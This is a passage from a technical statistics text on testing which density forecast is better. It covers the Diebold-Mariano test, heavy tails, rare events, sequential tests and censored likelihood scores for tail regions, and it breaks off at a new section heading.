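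In an example from Shin and Schor, changing the bandwidth hardly changes the statistic but does change the test's conclusion. The example compares the same survey with a no-change forecast for output growth in the current quarter, again over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The Bartlett statistic is 2.24 with the shorter Newey-West bandwidth and 2.26 with M = 9. Both would be significant with normal critical values, but with fixed-smoothing critical values the test rejects the null hypothesis only for M = 1, 2 or 3.

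Allowing for correlation does not always weaken a result. For unemployment a year ahead in the same decade, the test statistic is 2.19 with the truncated sum and 2.42 with the Bartlett estimate with M = 6, just above the Bartlett critical value of 2.41. The sine and cosine method gives 2.04, which is significant only at the 10% level. The result is too close to the critical value to support a strong conclusion.

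Shin and Schor's package plots the test's decision for a range of bandwidths, along with estimates of the size distortion and loss of power at each. If all reasonable bandwidths lead to the same decision, the choice does not matter. If they don't, researchers should say so. They should also choose the main bandwidth before looking at the results, because otherwise they could search for one that gives the result they want. Shin and Schor's default for Bartlett weights, 1.3√n rounded up, is a sensible choice.

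### Earthquakes in Italy

*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* applies the truncated sum to a much longer series of 5,514 daily forecasts, made from April 2005 to May 2020. It compares five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more over the next seven days in each of 8,993 cells covering Italy and its surroundings. Two, LM and FCM, describe how each earthquake triggers aftershocks. A third, LG, is based on a method for estimating short-term earthquake probabilities. The other two, SMA and LRWA, are weighted averages of these three, and Italy's official forecasting system uses SMA.

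For a cell with an expected count x and an observed count y, the study uses the Poisson score,

x − y log x,

where smaller is better. The log likelihood of a Poisson distribution with mean x is y log x − x − log y!, and the last term is the same for every model. The difference between two Poisson scores is therefore a difference in Poisson log likelihoods with the sign reversed.

The comparison makes sense even though earthquakes cluster and their counts therefore do not follow a Poisson distribution. If the true expected count is μ, a forecast of x has expected score x − μ log x, which is smallest at x = μ whatever the distribution. The test then compares forecasts of the expected count and does not assess the rest of the distribution.

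The study adds up the scores of all the cells for each day and takes the difference between two models' daily totals as d_t. Forecast periods that start up to six days apart overlap, so it truncates the variance estimate at lag 6. The average daily scores are 2.69 for LRWA, 2.71 for LM, 2.73 for SMA, 2.80 for FCM and 3.02 for LG. These are the test statistics, where a positive value favours the model named at the left:

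| | LM | SMA | FCM | LG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 1.17 | 1.64 | 2.27 | 2.84 |
| LM | | 0.60 | 1.56 | 2.45 |
| SMA | | | 2.46 | 3.05 |
| FCM | | | | 2.83 |

The study counts every pair of models as significantly different except LRWA and LM, LM and SMA, and LM and FCM. The pairs it counts as different include LRWA and SMA, which have a one-sided p-value of 0.05. A two-sided test is more appropriate when nobody has ranked the models in advance, and it would give a p-value of 0.10.

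SMA's lead over FCM is significant and LM's is not, even though SMA's is smaller (0.064 against 0.084). SMA is partly an average of FCM's forecasts, so the two models tend to do well and badly on the same days, and the standard error of their difference is about half that of the difference between LM and FCM.

The overlap also inflates the totals. LM's log likelihood exceeds LG's by 1,697 nats over the whole period, but each earthquake falls in seven forecast periods, so it counts seven times. Dividing by seven leaves about 242 nats for about 262 earthquakes.

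Seismologists had previously used a test that computes its variance only from cells and periods with earthquakes and ignores dependence. For LRWA against LM, it gives a statistic of 5.3 instead of 1.17. To check both tests, the study used two artificial models that swapped the FCM and LG forecasts at random each day and so were equally good. In 400 runs, the older test rejected at the 10% level 46.5% of the time, while the Diebold-Mariano p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Even with only the forecasts issued on Mondays, which do not overlap, the older test rejected 53% of the time.

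This simulation is a limited check on the truncation at lag 6, because swapping the models at random each day gives each daily difference a random sign, which removes the correlation between days. Another version of the simulation preserved that correlation by assigning a model to each cell at random and keeping the assignment fixed over time. The Diebold-Mariano test did well there too, but on weekly periods that did not overlap. Aftershock sequences can last for months, so the real score differences may stay correlated for much longer than six days. Repeating the tests with larger bandwidths would show whether the significant results hold.

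### Several series, or groups of observations

The study adds up the cells before running the test, so it does not need to model how earthquakes in neighbouring cells are related. The same approach works for forecasts of many countries, products or weather stations. We average the score differences across series on each date and apply the test to the resulting single series. The variance of this averaged series includes every correlation between series on the same date, and the long-run variance accounts for the correlation between dates.

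Treating each series and date as an independent observation can badly underestimate the variance, even if the correlations are tiny. If N series have score differences with equal variances and a correlation of r between any two, the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be under independence. This factor is 3.7 for ten series with r = 0.3, and about 10 for 8,993 cells with r = 0.001.

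Some data come in groups without any order in time, such as several questions about the same document or several patients from the same hospital. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

(1/n) × √( Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (d_i − mean(d)) )² ).

If the differences within a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. The groups must be independent, and there should be many of them, because the number of groups now serves as the sample size instead of the number of observations.

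With few groups, a simpler method by Ibragimov and Müller takes the average difference in each of q groups and runs an ordinary t-test on the q averages, with q − 1 degrees of freedom. It also works for a time series cut into q consecutive blocks, provided the blocks are long enough to be nearly independent. However, it has less power. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 observations and h = 1, its power was 19% with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten, compared with 81% for the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test. The method also gives each group equal weight, however many observations it contains, so if A's lead differs between large and small groups, it tests the average across groups rather than the average across observations.

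The right grouping depends on whether the conclusion should extend to new series. Averaging across 30 countries on each date tests which method forecasts better for those 30 countries. To generalize to other countries, a researcher has to treat the 30 as a sample and allow for A's lead being persistently larger in some than in others. One common formula adds the variance with dates as groups to the variance with countries as groups, then subtracts the ordinary variance, which both include. The formula leaves out correlation between different countries on different dates, and its result, like the truncated sum, can be negative.

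## Rare events and extreme log losses

A better variance estimate does not help when the result depends on one or two observations. The log score has no lower limit, so a single outcome that a model considered very unlikely can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. If no such outcome has occurred yet, we cannot tell from the sample how large the loss would be. Both problems can arise even when the observations are independent.

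In the eight-observation example, suppose the largest outcome had been 10 instead of 2.1. Forecast A, the normal density with standard deviation 1, would score 36.8 nats below B on it, and B would lead by 34 nats in total. Yet the test statistic would be only −0.92. A larger outcome would bring the statistic closer to −1 but never past it, because one huge difference raises the standard error as fast as the mean. The test therefore does not reject equal predictive ability, although choosing A over B would be unwise.

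### Infinite scores

If only one forecast gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs, its log score is minus infinity, so the average score difference is infinite and the Diebold-Mariano statistic is undefined. If both forecasts do, the score difference d_t is undefined.

Zeros often come from the way people construct forecasts. A forecaster who reports the past frequency of an event will forecast 0% until the event first occurs. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use a baseline that avoids this by adding half an event to the count and one period to the total, so after 100 periods without an event it gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. Rounding to whole percentages can also produce zeros, and so can software. Double-precision arithmetic rounds a standard normal density 39 standard deviations from the mean to zero, so a program that computes the density before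 taking the logarithm will return minus infinity. Computing the log density directly avoids the error.

An infinite loss is fair in one respect, because a forecast that gives zero probability to an event that can happen has infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. But the held-out loss is infinite only if the event occurs in the sample.

### When the score difference has finite variance

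If the two models forecast normal densities with different variances, d_t grows with y_t², so the normal limit requires the outcome to have a finite moment of order slightly above four. A Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has finite moments only of orders below ν. With three degrees of freedom, the outcome has a finite variance but d_t does not.

Now suppose both forecasts have power-law tails, so that far from zero f_A(y) is roughly C_A × |y|^−(a+1) and f_B(y) is roughly C_B × |y|^−(b+1). Then

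d_t ≈ log(C_A/C_B) + (b − a) × log|y_t|,

which grows only logarithmically, or not at all if a = b. If the outcome has a power-law tail as well, the probability that log|y_t| exceeds x falls exponentially in x, so every moment of d_t is finite. An outcome of 20 gives a difference of −149 nats between our two normal forecasts, but only 4.9 nats between t densities with three and six degrees of freedom.

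| The two forecasts | Growth of d_t | Finite moments the outcome needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, different variances | y² | slightly more than four |
| One normal, one with a power-law tail | y² | slightly more than four |
| Normal, same variance, different means | \|y\| | slightly more than two |
| Laplace, different scales | \|y\| | slightly more than two |
| Both with power-law tails | at most log\|y\| | any positive number |

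If both forecasts track a changing volatility σ_t, the tails that matter are those of the standardized outcome y_t/σ_t, which are often thinner.

### The limit when the variance is infinite

A variable has tail index κ if the probability that its size exceeds x falls roughly like x^−κ. Its moments of order below κ are finite, and those of order above κ are not. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that squaring a variable halves its tail index, and they cite evidence that stock returns have an index of about 3. If two normal forecasts of such returns had different fixed variances, their score differences would then have an index of 1.5, and so a finite mean but infinite variance.

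The largest of n such differences is of order n^(2/3), as is the random error in their sum. The average difference therefore converges at the rate n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving its typical error takes eight times as much data.

Frederiksen and colleagues study the statistic

T = Σ d_t / √(Σ d_t²),

which is the simple Diebold-Mariano statistic with the root mean square in place of s. They prove that if the tail index is between 1 and 2, dependence fades fast enough and extreme values do not form long clusters, T converges under the null hypothesis to a ratio of two dependent variables. The numerator and the square of the denominator follow stable distributions, a family that preserves its shape when one adds independent copies. (The normal is the only member with a finite variance.) They discuss squared error and a loss for quantile forecasts, not log scores, but the theorem covers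 any series of differences that meets its conditions, so it extends directly to d_t.

How badly the normal critical values fail depends on whether the extreme differences fall mostly on one side. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of extreme differences that are positive and negative. For independent differences, the mean of the limit is

(p₊ − p₋) × Γ((1 − κ)/2) / (√π × Γ(1 − κ/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function. With symmetric tails this is zero. But if the outcomes follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the variance of 1.848 at which our forecasts A and B tie, all the extreme differences are negative. The statistic then has a mean of 0.76 in the limit instead of zero. Most samples contain too few of the outcomes that punish A, so the test leans towards A, the overconfident forecast.

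In a simulation, Frederiksen and colleagues generated autocorrelated differences with mean zero and 90% of the extremes on one side. These are the percentages of 10,000 samples in which nominal 5% tests rejected:

| Tail index | Diebold-Mariano, n = 1,000 | Diebold-Mariano, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 15.1 |
| 1.3 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
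| 1.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

A hundred times as much data barely improves the Diebold-Mariano test at the lower tail indices. With symmetric tails, its rejection rate stayed between 3.0% and 7.6% at every index, so the 70% rate requires both very heavy tails and strong asymmetry. At an index of 1.5, which stock returns suggest, the rate is about 17%, but it could be higher when comparing two normal densities because all the extremes fall on one side.

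### Subsampling

The last two columns of the table come from a test that takes its critical values from the data:

1. Compute T on the full sample.
2. Choose a block length b. Frederiksen and colleagues use 1.5√n, rounded down, which gives 47 for n = 1,000.
3. Compute the same statistic on each of the n − b + 1 overlapping blocks of b consecutive differences.
4. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T lies below the 2.5% quantile or above the 97.5% quantile of the block statistics.

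Under the null hypothesis, a block statistic has the same limiting distribution as T whether or not the variance is finite, so the researcher does not need to estimate the tail index or the long-run variance. If the null is false, T grows faster than the block statistics because it uses more data. The method needs long series. With 40 observations there are only 32 blocks, and the 2.5% quantile is the smallest block statistic. Even with 100,000 observations, the test rejected three times as often as it should have when the tail index was 1.1.

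If the index is below 1, the mean of d_t is infinite or undefined. This happens when the outcomes have infinite variance and the forecasts are normal with different variances. T then converges to a limiting distribution instead of growing, and neither test reliably detects the difference, however long the series. Frederiksen and colleagues propose multiplying T by the average size of the differences, which does grow.

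They applied both tests to ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar, over 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. One GARCH model was significantly better than each of the nine other methods by the Diebold-Mariano test, but not significantly better than any of three simple rolling windows by the subsampling test. In the comparison with the 500-day window, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was 3.76, while T was 5.23, between its critical values of −2.09 and 6.29. The loss differences had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the rolling window had the larger loss in 86% of the most extreme ones.

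Heavy tails alone probably do not explain those critical values. By the formula for the mean, extremes that count against the rolling window should pull T towards values that favour the window when the null is true, but the critical values are shifted the other way. The block statistics do not subtract the sample mean, so a real advantage for the GARCH model would shift them in the direction observed, and so would long runs of days on which the same method did slightly better. Frederiksen and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts the mean, which would be a useful check.

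### A rare event

The normal approximation can also fail when d_t is bounded. Suppose forecast A always gives an event a 1% chance and B always gives it 2%. Then

d_t = log(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102 if the event does not happen,

d_t = log(0.01/0.02) = −0.693 if it does.

Model A's log likelihood is 0.0102 higher than model B's when the event does not occur, which is almost every time, and 0.693 lower when it does, a difference 68 times as large. The null hypothesis of equal predictive ability is true if the event's real probability π satisfies (1 − π) × 0.0102 = π × 0.693, which gives π = 1.44%.

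At that rate, 23% of samples of 100 observations contain no event. Every score difference in such a sample is 0.0102, so the estimated variance is zero and the statistic is infinite, in favour of A. The statistic is 0.44 with one event and −0.40 with two. Significance in favour of B requires at least seven events, which happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. A nominal 5% test that counts an infinite statistic as a rejection therefore rejects a true null hypothesis 23% of the time, nearly always in favour of A, which gives the event the lower probability. If B is exactly right and the true rate is 2%, the test still rejects in favour of A in 13% of samples and in favour of B in 0.4%.

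Because both forecasts are constant, an exact test can compare the number of events with a binomial distribution at a rate of 1.44%. To favour A at the one-sided 2.5% level, this test would need 254 observations without an event.

If the true rate is 2%, the sample-size formula gives about 5,000 observations, containing about 100 events, to detect B's advantage with 80% power. If the event were ten times rarer, with forecasts of 0.1% and 0.2% and a true rate of 0.2%, the required sample would be ten times larger, about 50,000 observations, but would still contain about 100 events.

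### Misses as the sample size

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a result of this kind for interval forecasts. A 99% prediction interval should contain the outcome 99% of the time. The usual score is a penalty equal to the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside, a large multiple of the distance by which it missed. When both intervals contain the outcome, the score difference is the difference in width, which is known beforehand. Only misses add new information, and 10,000 observations of 99% intervals contain little more than a hundred of them.

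Let H be the distance between the two intervals' endpoints and Δ the true difference in expected score. For some pairs of intervals, Coelho shows that any test whose two error rates are both at most δ needs about

(H/Δ)² × log(1/(4δ))

expected misses of the narrower interval. The proof uses bounded outcomes, so the difficulty is rarity and not heavy tails. Similar results hold for forecasts of extreme quantiles and of expected shortfall, a bank's average loss on its worst days. They do not carry over to every comparison of log scores, because two densities that differ in the centre can be told apart by ordinary outcomes. They are a good guide when the densities differ only in the tails.

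With no misses in the sample, the Diebold-Mariano test favours the narrower interval even if the wider one is better, just as it favours the 1% forecast when no event occurs. Coelho simulated samples of 250 observations to compare two 99% intervals with equal expected scores. The test wrongly favoured the narrower interval in 12.0% of samples with normal outcomes and 18.6% with heavy-tailed ones, against a nominal 2.5% in each direction. The rate was above 5% in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses. Harvey and colleagues' small-sample factor and a fixed-smoothing test changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they correct the variance estimate but not the skewness that causes the problem.

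A bootstrap-t test did much better. It draws many samples with replacement from the observed score differences, recalculates the statistic on each relative to the original mean, and takes its critical values from the results. This captures the skewness. The error rate was at most 3.6%, except in the smallest design, with four expected misses, where it was 6.4%. But the bootstrap can only redraw differences that are already in the sample. In the example with 1% and 2% forecasts, a sample without an event contains only identical differences, so every resample is identical too.

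Coelho also compared six models of stock-market risk on seven indices, in windows of 250 days, the length that bank regulators use. The median window had nine days on which the return fell below at least one of the two compared models' 97.5% loss thresholds. Of the significant results, 73% favoured the model that predicted smaller losses. Of those, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of the significant results that favoured the more conservative model. The 95% interval for the difference between these two rates is wide, from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, partly because the same crises hit all the indices.

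### Log scores computed by simulation

For many Bayesian models nobody can write down the predictive density, so researchers estimate it. They draw M sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution, compute the density of the outcome under each, and average. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that this works badly for the observations that matter most. The average p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the true predictive density p, but its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave. For large M,

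bias of log p̂ ≈ −Var(p̂)/(2p²), variance of log p̂ ≈ Var(p̂)/p².

For an outlier, only a few extreme draws give the outcome appreciable density, so p̂ varies a lot relative to p. If the outcomes are normal with a known variance, the bias grows exponentially with the squared distance between the outcome and the posterior mean. With 1,000 independent draws from a posterior as informative as ten observations, their formula gives a harmless bias of −0.0002 nats for an outcome two standard deviations from the mean. At eight standard deviations, the bias is −0.06 nats and the simulation error has a standard deviation of 0.36 nats. The bias tends to be worse in models with many dimensions.

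This error cancels in d_t only if the two models have the same amount of it. It counts more against the model with more uncertain parameters, and collecting more held-out observations does not remove it.

Simulation can also bring back the problem of infinite variance. When the mean and variance are unknown, the exact predictive density of a normal model is a Student t density, which has power-law tails. A simulation estimate of that density averages finitely many normal densities, so it has normal tails. The estimated score difference between two models can therefore grow with y² even when the exact difference grows only logarithmically.

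When one can integrate out some of the parameters by algebra, the remaining average fits the tails much better. More generally, Gustafsson and Villani recommend using the identity that makes a log marginal likelihood a sum of one-step log scores. The total held-out log score is then

log p(y_1, …, y_N) − log p(y_1, …, y_R),

and they find that good estimates of the two terms give a far more accurate total. A Diebold-Mariano test also needs the individual differences, for the standard error. The same subtraction can supply them one observation at a time, but at the cost of a separate marginal likelihood for each date. A sensible compromise is to do this only for outliers. In leave-one-out cross-validation, Gustafsson and Villani found it more efficient than the usual advice to refit the model without each observation that the software flags.

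### Floors and mixtures

The simplest protection against extreme scores is a floor, which replaces any probability below some small ε with ε before taking the logarithm. The resulting score is bounded but, as Choe and Ramdas note, no longer proper. Suppose the floor is 1% and a forecaster believes that an event has a 2% chance. Reporting 2% gives an expected score of −0.098, while reporting 0% gives a better one, −0.092, because the forecaster gains when the event does not happen and the floor limits the loss when it does. With this floor, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting 0% for any event they believe is less likely than about 2.7%.

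Another option is to keep the ordinary log score but replace each forecast density f with (1 − ε)f + εg, where g is a fixed density with heavy tails. With ε = 0.01, this lowers a forecast's score by at most 0.01 nats on any observation. For very extreme outcomes, both mixtures are nearly equal to εg, so d_t goes to zero. If g is a t density with three degrees of freedom, the difference between our two normal forecasts never falls below −5.4 nats, and the normal approximation no longer depends on the outcome's moments. But the test now compares the amended forecasts. At an outcome of 10, A's deficit shrinks from 36.8 nats to 0.21, which hides nearly all of its failure. Using the mixture is reasonable if users would apply the same safeguard in practice, and they should choose ε and g before seeing the results. Floors, mixtures and tail-focused scores cannot make up for events that have not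 occurred.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Sequential tests replace the normal approximation with an error guarantee that holds at every sample size. People who watch scores as they arrive are tempted to stop once a result is significant. In a simulation from Henzi and Ziegel's *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), checking a nominal 5% t-test at 150, 300 and 450 observations, and again at the planned 600, raised its false rejection rate to 12%.

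Henzi and Ziegel's method works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, for yes-or-no events and forecasts strictly between 0 and 1. Let κ_t now be the event probability at which the two forecasts tie, 1.44% in our example, and let π_t be the tester's own guess, on the side of κ_t that the null hypothesis excludes. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by

π_t/κ_t if the event happens, and (1 − π_t)/(1 − κ_t) if it does not.

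If the null hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can reject as soon as it does. To test whether B is at least as good as A, suppose the tester guesses that the probability of an event is 1%. Each observation without an event multiplies the capital by 1.0045, so after 100 of them it is 1.57. On the same data the Diebold-Mariano statistic is infinite. The capital would reach 20 after 668 observations without an event. With a guess of zero it would take only 207, but a single event would wipe out the capital.

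The test requires no bound on the log score because d_t has only two possible values, both known in advance. Its drawbacks are lower power than the t-test and the Diebold-Mariano test, and a null hypothesis that one forecast is at least as good as the other at every date. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, but that would be little help in deciding which forecaster to trust.

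Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average expected score difference so far, where each expectation is based on what was known before the outcome. Their confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and with a probability of at least 95%, every interval contains the true average at its sample size. The method does not assume stationarity or fading dependence, but d_t must stay within limits known in advance. On 25,165 baseball games, using a squared-error score for probabilities, the final interval for the average advantage of betting odds over forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight was 0.0006 to 0.0027.

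The log score violates their condition, and they offer three alternatives. The first is the improper floor. The second is an approximate confidence sequence that, like the Diebold-Mariano test, needs slightly more than two finite moments. In Coelho's simulations with 99% intervals, a sequence of this kind wrongly excluded zero at some point in 58% to 75% of samples. The third, for yes-or-no events, divides each d_t by the value it would have had if the outcome had favored A. This ratio cannot exceed 1, which is enough to give an upper limit on A's relative skill. In our example, the ratio is 1 without an event and −68 with one. Dividing changes the weight of each observation, so when forecasts vary, a zero average ratio is not the same as equal expected log scores.

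Coelho's own confidence sequence seems better suited to the log scores of such events. It measures each difference from a value known in advance, and requires only that the range of possible differences be known before the outcome. Coelho does not discuss log scores, but forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 meet this condition without a floor or a change of weights. However, in the interval simulations the confidence sequence needed about two to three times as many observations as the Diebold-Mariano test for the same power.

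*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) presents a method for comparing many forecasters at once, which assumes that score differences have tails no heavier than exponential. CRPS differences meet this condition. The log-score difference between our two normal forecasts meets it if the outcomes are normal, but not if they follow a t distribution.

For continuous outcomes, some assumption about the tails is unavoidable. Coelho proves for expected shortfall that, without one, no test can show the less cautious forecast to be better. The argument carries over to two normal densities with different variances. Suppose the narrower density, A, is better than the wider one, B. Mixing in a one-in-a-billion chance of a sufficiently enormous outcome would make B better, but no realistic sample could distinguish the two situations. A test that rarely favours A wrongly in the altered situation can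 therefore rarely favour A in the original one. Concluding that A is worse needs no such assumption, because A's lead on any one observation cannot exceed a known limit.

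## Comparing forecasts in one region of the outcome

Many users of density forecasts care about only some outcomes. A bank's risk managers worry about large losses, and a central bank may mainly want to know how likely inflation is to leave its target range. A forecast that is poor everywhere else could still be useful to them, so they want a test that compares forecasts only in the region that matters.

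The obvious approach is to give each outcome a weight w(y) between 0 and 1 and to use

w(y) × log f(y)

as the score. Amisano and Giacomini proposed this for their test of forecasting methods. A risk manager could set the weight to 1 for returns below some threshold r and to 0 for all others, which ranks the forecasts by their log scores on bad days. Unfortunately, this weighted log score is not proper. It rewards forecasts for putting too much probability in the region.

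### Why the weighted score favours fat tails

Diks and colleagues use two densities to illustrate the problem. Let A be the standard normal and B a Student t density with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1. B's density is higher than A's everywhere below about −2.5. At −3, for example, it is 1.7 times as high, so A's log score is 0.55 nats lower. If only outcomes below −2.5 are scored, A will almost certainly have the lower total score, even when the data come from A.

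The ordinary log score penalizes B for its fat tails, because B's density is lower than A's at distances between about 0.7 and 2.5 from zero, where many outcomes fall. The weighted score leaves those outcomes out, so it does not penalize B for the extra tail probability.

We can work out what a forecaster should report to get the best expected weighted score. Let p be the true density and c the integral of w(y)p(y). Then

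E[w(Y) log f(Y)] = ∫ w(y) p(y) log f(y) dy = c × ∫ q(y) log f(y) dy, where q(y) = w(y)p(y)/c.

Since q is a density, the last integral is the expected log score of f for outcomes drawn from q, and the best choice of f is q. The forecaster should therefore report q, which is proportional to the weight times the true density. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that the same holds for any proper score multiplied by a weight.

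With a threshold weight, the best report gives no probability to outcomes above the threshold. A forecaster who believes A thinks an outcome below −2.5 has a 0.6% chance. By reporting such an outcome as certain, the forecaster would gain 5.1 nats each time one occurred and lose nothing otherwise.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is normal with variance 2/3 around a mean μ, which itself varies from one observation to the next with variance 1/3. The perfect forecast knows μ and reports the correct density. A second forecast ignores μ and always reports a standard normal density, which is correct for someone without that information. A third knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. These are the average log scores over 10,000 observations, with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

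| Forecast | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Ignores μ | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Adds 2.5 to μ | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The biased forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, and μ accounts for only a third of that, 0.69. The rest is unpredictable noise. For these outcomes, the perfect forecast is centred 1.37 too low on average, while the biased one is centred only 1.13 too high. If μ explained more of the variation, the perfect forecast would score best on the largest outcomes too, so the problem arises mainly when outcomes are hard to predict.

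Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, forecasters benefit from predicting disasters all the time. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

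The same reversal occurs in their forecasts of US economic growth. Over the whole period, an autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility had a better average log score for the current quarter than one with constant volatility (0.833 against 1.044, lower being better). On the worst 10% or so of quarters, the constant-volatility model scored better (1.626 against 2.016). On high-inflation quarters alone, all four of their models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

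Selecting observations by the forecast instead of the outcome does not cause this problem. A bank can compare two models on the days when one of them predicted high risk, because it knew the prediction before it observed the return.

### Conditional and censored likelihood

Diks and colleagues found two ways to score forecasts in one region without rewarding them for exaggerating its probability. They imagine learning the outcome in two stages. We first learn whether it is at or below the threshold r, an event with forecast probability F(r), and then we learn its exact value. If the outcome is in this tail, the forecast density of its exact value is f(y)/F(r).

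The conditional likelihood score uses only the second stage, and only for tail outcomes:

log(f(y)/F(r)) if y ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by F(r) removes any gain from inflating the whole tail, but it also discards the forecast's probability of a tail outcome. A forecast that puts 1% of its probability below r gets the same score as one that puts 10% there if their tails have the same shape. This is a serious drawback for a bank that needs to know how often it will suffer large losses.

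The censored likelihood score uses the first stage as well:

log f(y) if y ≤ r, and log(1 − F(r)) otherwise.

The censored likelihood score depends on both the shape of the forecast density in the tail and the tail's total probability. It ignores only how the forecast divides the remaining probability among outcomes above r. It is the ordinary log score applied to data that record tail outcomes exactly and all others only as "above r". The proof that the true density has the best expected log score therefore still applies, and a forecast can match that score only if its density is correct throughout the tail.

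Someone without a precise threshold can use a weight that falls gradually from 1 to 0. With W for the integral of w(y)f(y), the two scores become

conditional: w(y) × log(f(y)/W)

censored: w(y) × log f(y) + (1 − w(y)) × log(1 − W).

If the weight is 1 everywhere, both reduce to the ordinary log score.

For the normal density A and the t density B, with a threshold of −2.5, the three scores give these differences in nats, where a positive number favours A. The last column assumes that A is true:

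| Score | Outcome of −3 | Any outcome above −2.5 | Expected total over 2,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | −0.547 | 0 | −4.4 |
| Conditional | 0.081 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Censored | −0.547 | 0.0055 | 6.5 |

About 12 of the 2,000 outcomes should fall below −2.5. The censored score penalizes A on most of them, just as the weighted score does. But it also gives A a little credit for each of the other 1,988, because A put a 99.4% probability on an outcome above −2.5 and B put only 98.8% there. Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of this kind. The average weighted difference was almost always negative, while the other two scores correctly favoured the normal, and the censored score did so more strongly.

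The censored score also corrects the ranking of the forecasts in Lerch and colleagues' simulation of the dilemma. When the region of interest is everything above 1.64, the average penalty is 0.164 for the perfect forecast, 0.204 for the forecast that ignores μ, and 2.205 for the biased forecast.

### Rejections in favour of the wrong density

Diks and colleagues then ran one-sided 5% Diebold-Mariano tests between the same two densities for a range of thresholds, with 500 and 2,000 observations. When the data were normal and the threshold was below −2 or between 0 and 2, the test with weighted scores almost never favoured the normal density and often found the t density significantly better. This error was more frequent with 2,000 observations than with 500 because the expected weighted difference favours the t density at these thresholds. The expected difference changes sign as the threshold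 moves because the t density is higher than the normal near zero as well as in the tails.

Tests using the conditional and censored scores significantly favoured the wrong density less than 5% of the time, with one exception. When the data came from the t distribution and the threshold was far out in the left tail, the censored score favoured the normal too often at n = 500. This happened considerably less often at n = 2,000.

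This exception is another case of the rare-event problem, because every outcome above the threshold slightly favours the density with the lighter tail. With a threshold of −2.5 and 250 outcomes from the t distribution, about 5% of samples contain no outcome in the tail, and in those samples the statistic is infinite in favour of the normal.

### Daily returns on the S&P 500

To see whether the choice of score matters in practice, Diks and colleagues compared two models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to March 2008. Both models used an autoregression with five lags for the mean and a GARCH model for changing volatility, but one assumed Student t shocks and the other Laplace shocks. They re-estimated each model on a rolling window of R = 2,000 days, which left n = 5,115 forecasts. The threshold for each day was the 5% or 1% quantile of the returns in the window.

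They also tried an older score, the censored normal likelihood, which converts each outcome to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability under the forecast and scores that value with the normal density. Like the weighted score, it tends to favour fat tails. In these results a positive number favours the t model:

| Score | Mean difference, 5% tail | Statistic | Mean difference, 1% tail | Statistic |
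|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | −0.0053 | −4.82 | −0.0032 | −3.84 |
| Censored normal | −0.0081 | −5.27 | −0.0068 | −4.38 |
| Conditional | 0.0016 | 2.33 | 0.0008 | 1.82 |
| Censored | 0.0016 | 1.54 | 0.0012 | 1.37 |

The two improper scores overwhelmingly favour the Laplace model, which has the fatter tails in most windows. The two proper scores favour the t model, but much less clearly. Neither censored result is significant at the 5% level, and the conditional result is significant only for the 5% tail.

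Diks and colleagues therefore also checked the models' Value-at-Risk, the loss that has a given small probability of being exceeded under the forecast. If a model is right, returns should fall below its 5% quantile on 5% of days and below its 1% quantile on 1% of days. For the t model, the figures were 5.3% and 1.04%, close enough for the differences to be chance (p-values of 0.30 and 0.80). For the Laplace model, they were 4.1% and 0.55% (p-values of 0.0016 and 0.0004). A test of the average loss beyond the 1% quantile also rejected the Laplace model, though only just (p-value of 0.0485).

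The Laplace model overstated the risk. Its average 1% quantile was a loss of 2.79%, compared with 2.47% for the t model. A bank that relied on the weighted score would have chosen the Laplace model and hedged more than it needed to. These checks are stronger evidence for the t model than the proper scores are.

### Is it better not to weight at all?

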